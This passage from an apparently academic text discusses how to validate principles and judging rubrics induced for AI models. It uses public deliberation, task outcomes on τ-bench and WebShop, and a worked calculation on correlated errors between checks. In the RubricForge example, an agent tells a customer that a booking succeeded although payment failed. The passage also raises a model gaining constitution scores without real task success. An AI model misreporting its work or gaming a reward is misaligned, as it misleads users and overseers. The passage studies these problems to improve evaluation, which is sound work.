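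It is also worth comparing the list of principles that participants propose with the list induced from preference data. Participants can propose rules about anything, including qualities that never varied between the responses in a preference dataset. But few members of the public would think to propose "avoid numbered lists in short answers", although they might well agree with it. A principle on both lists has support from two very different methods. If a principle is on only one list, the other method may have been unable to find it.

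Deliberation has its own biases. Participants voted on general statements without seeing how each would change a model's answers, so uncontroversial generalities had an advantage. Broad support can also hide disagreement about what a word means. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean physical assault and another includes repressed hostility, so one may accept evidence that a test measures aggressiveness while the other is rightly unconvinced. As with other forms of endorsement, the remedy is to have participants apply the principles to cases and see whether they still agree.

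The participants' votes are evidence about what makes a good standard and little else. The participants had no connection with the annotators of any preference dataset, so a mismatch between their votes and an induced constitution would not show that the constitution misdescribed those annotators.

### Whether the task succeeded

For some tasks, researchers can check directly whether a response worked. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer-service requests for a shop and an airline. An agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state, regardless of how the conversation looks.

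Their method, RubricForge, starts with a general rubric, which a judge model uses to mark recorded attempts as successes or failures. A language model reads the cases the judge got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. The program keeps a new version if it does at least as well as the best so far on separate validation cases. The final rubric has five criteria, including that the agent verified the order and that its tools reported no errors. The judge then applies it to tasks not used in the induction.

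On 62 test cases, the induced rubric was right 77.4% of the time and the general one 72.6%. The difference came from three failed attempts that only the induced rubric identified. In one, the booking system reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The general rubric was never right where the induced one was wrong, but if the two were equally accurate, three disagreements would all favor the same rubric a quarter of the time by chance.

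Quinn and colleagues put more weight on *false passes*, in which the judge marks a failure as a success. These fell by a third, from nine to six of the 52 failures, though the paper describes this as roughly half as many. The judge recognised only two of the ten real successes with either rubric, and marking every attempt as a failure would have been 83.9% accurate. The agent and judge were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so a stronger judge might benefit more from the same criteria.

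On a second benchmark, WebShop, where agents look for a product that matches a request, the induced rubric wrongly passed 22 of the 47 failed attempts and the general one passed 23. The induced rubric ranked the attempts a little better, but its scores were further from the true ones on average.

The study doesn't validate principles induced from preferences, because task outcomes guided the induction from the start. Like other held-out tests, it takes its training and test labels from the same source. It is more useful because the labels record something people want for its own sake, so agreeing with them is much closer to the rubric's purpose. The labels also can't contain a consistent quirk in how people judge conversations, because nobody judged the conversations.

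To test preference-based principles, researchers could ask people which of two recorded attempts at a task they prefer, induce a constitution from their choices, and score it on both held-out preferences and task success. If annotators tend to prefer a fluent agent that announces a booking it never made, the constitution could score well on preferences and badly on success. Comparing the two scores would show how closely annotators' preferences track success.

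Outcomes are evidence of whether the principles are good for a particular task, but only for the parts of it that someone measures. An agent could mislead a customer about a refund and still leave the database in the correct state. Many conversations, such as those about grief or politics, have no agreed outcome to check. Where an outcome can be checked, doing so is especially valuable for principles used as rewards. Cronbach and Meehl cite the point that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their performance at school, the test is a poor measure of what the school teaches. Likewise, if training on a constitution raises a model's score under that constitution but not its success at tasks, the constitution is a poor measure of quality, even if it predicted the labels well before training.

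### If every standard is a human judgement

A sceptic can object that none of these standards is external. Experts wrote the rubrics in RubricBench, participants voted in the public deliberation, and somebody decided which database state counts as success. Psychology's criteria were often judgements too. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes research that tried to predict faculty members' ratings of new PhD graduates. If human judgement needs validation, each standard seems to need another to validate it, without end.

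Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge the objection and quote the phrase "infinite frustration" to describe trying to relate every criterion to a more ultimate one. They reply that a criterion doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with touch, but also because the readings were more consistent and revealed regularities, such as stable melting points. Eventually people trusted the thermometer over their hands, even though touch had been the original criterion.

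The analogy fits claims about what annotators cared about better than claims about whether a principle is good. What annotators cared about is a fact about people, and several imperfect measures of it can gradually correct one another. Whether a principle is good depends partly on what ought to matter, and there is no fixed reference like a melting point to check that against. Better evidence can show what a principle leads to and who accepts it, but people will still have to decide whether that is enough. Every method of choosing principles has this limit, including writing them by hand, so it is no reason to prefer the original labels.

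What the reply needs is a set of standards that go wrong in different ways:

| Source of evidence | Mainly bears on | A likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' written reasons | What annotators cared about | Repeating the handbook, or explaining a choice after the fact |
| Annotators' endorsement | What annotators cared about | Accepting any reason that sounds respectable |
| Rubrics written by others | Whether the principles are good | Overlooking what users want |
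| Acceptance by affected people | Whether the principles are good | Misjudging effects they have not experienced |
| Public deliberation | Whether the principles are good | Favouring vague statements |
| Task outcomes | Whether the principles are good for that task | Ignoring whatever the success check leaves out |

A calculation shows why the differences matter. Suppose a principle is equally likely to state a value or a quirk, and that a check passes 80% of values and 20% of quirks. After one pass, the chance that the principle states a value is 80%. Now add a second check that is just as accurate. On a share $c$ of principles, it repeats the first check's verdict, right or wrong, because the two have the same bias. On the rest, it is independent. How far two passes favour a value $V$ over a quirk $Q$ is then

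$$\frac{P(\text{both pass} \mid V)}{P(\text{both pass} \mid Q)} = \frac{0.8\,\big(c + 0.8(1-c)\big)}{0.2\,\big(c + 0.2(1-c)\big)}$$

| Verdicts the second check repeats | How often the checks agree | Chance of a value after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% |
| Half | 84% | 86% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

As the two checks share more error, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. In this example, agreement between an expert panel and a public survey on 84% of principles is weaker evidence than agreement on 68%, so reporting only the agreement rate could make the weaker evidence look stronger.

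Researchers can estimate how often the experts and the public make the same mistakes by mixing decoys, principles that are clearly bad, with the induced principles both groups judge. The decoys could include "Prefer the response that repeats itself" and "Prefer the response that flatters the user", worded as attractively as possible. If each group approves a fifth of the decoys and their errors are independent, both will approve the same decoy about 4% of the time. If both approve the same decoy 15% of the time, they share most of their mistakes, and a third check of a different kind, such as task outcomes, would help more than a larger survey.
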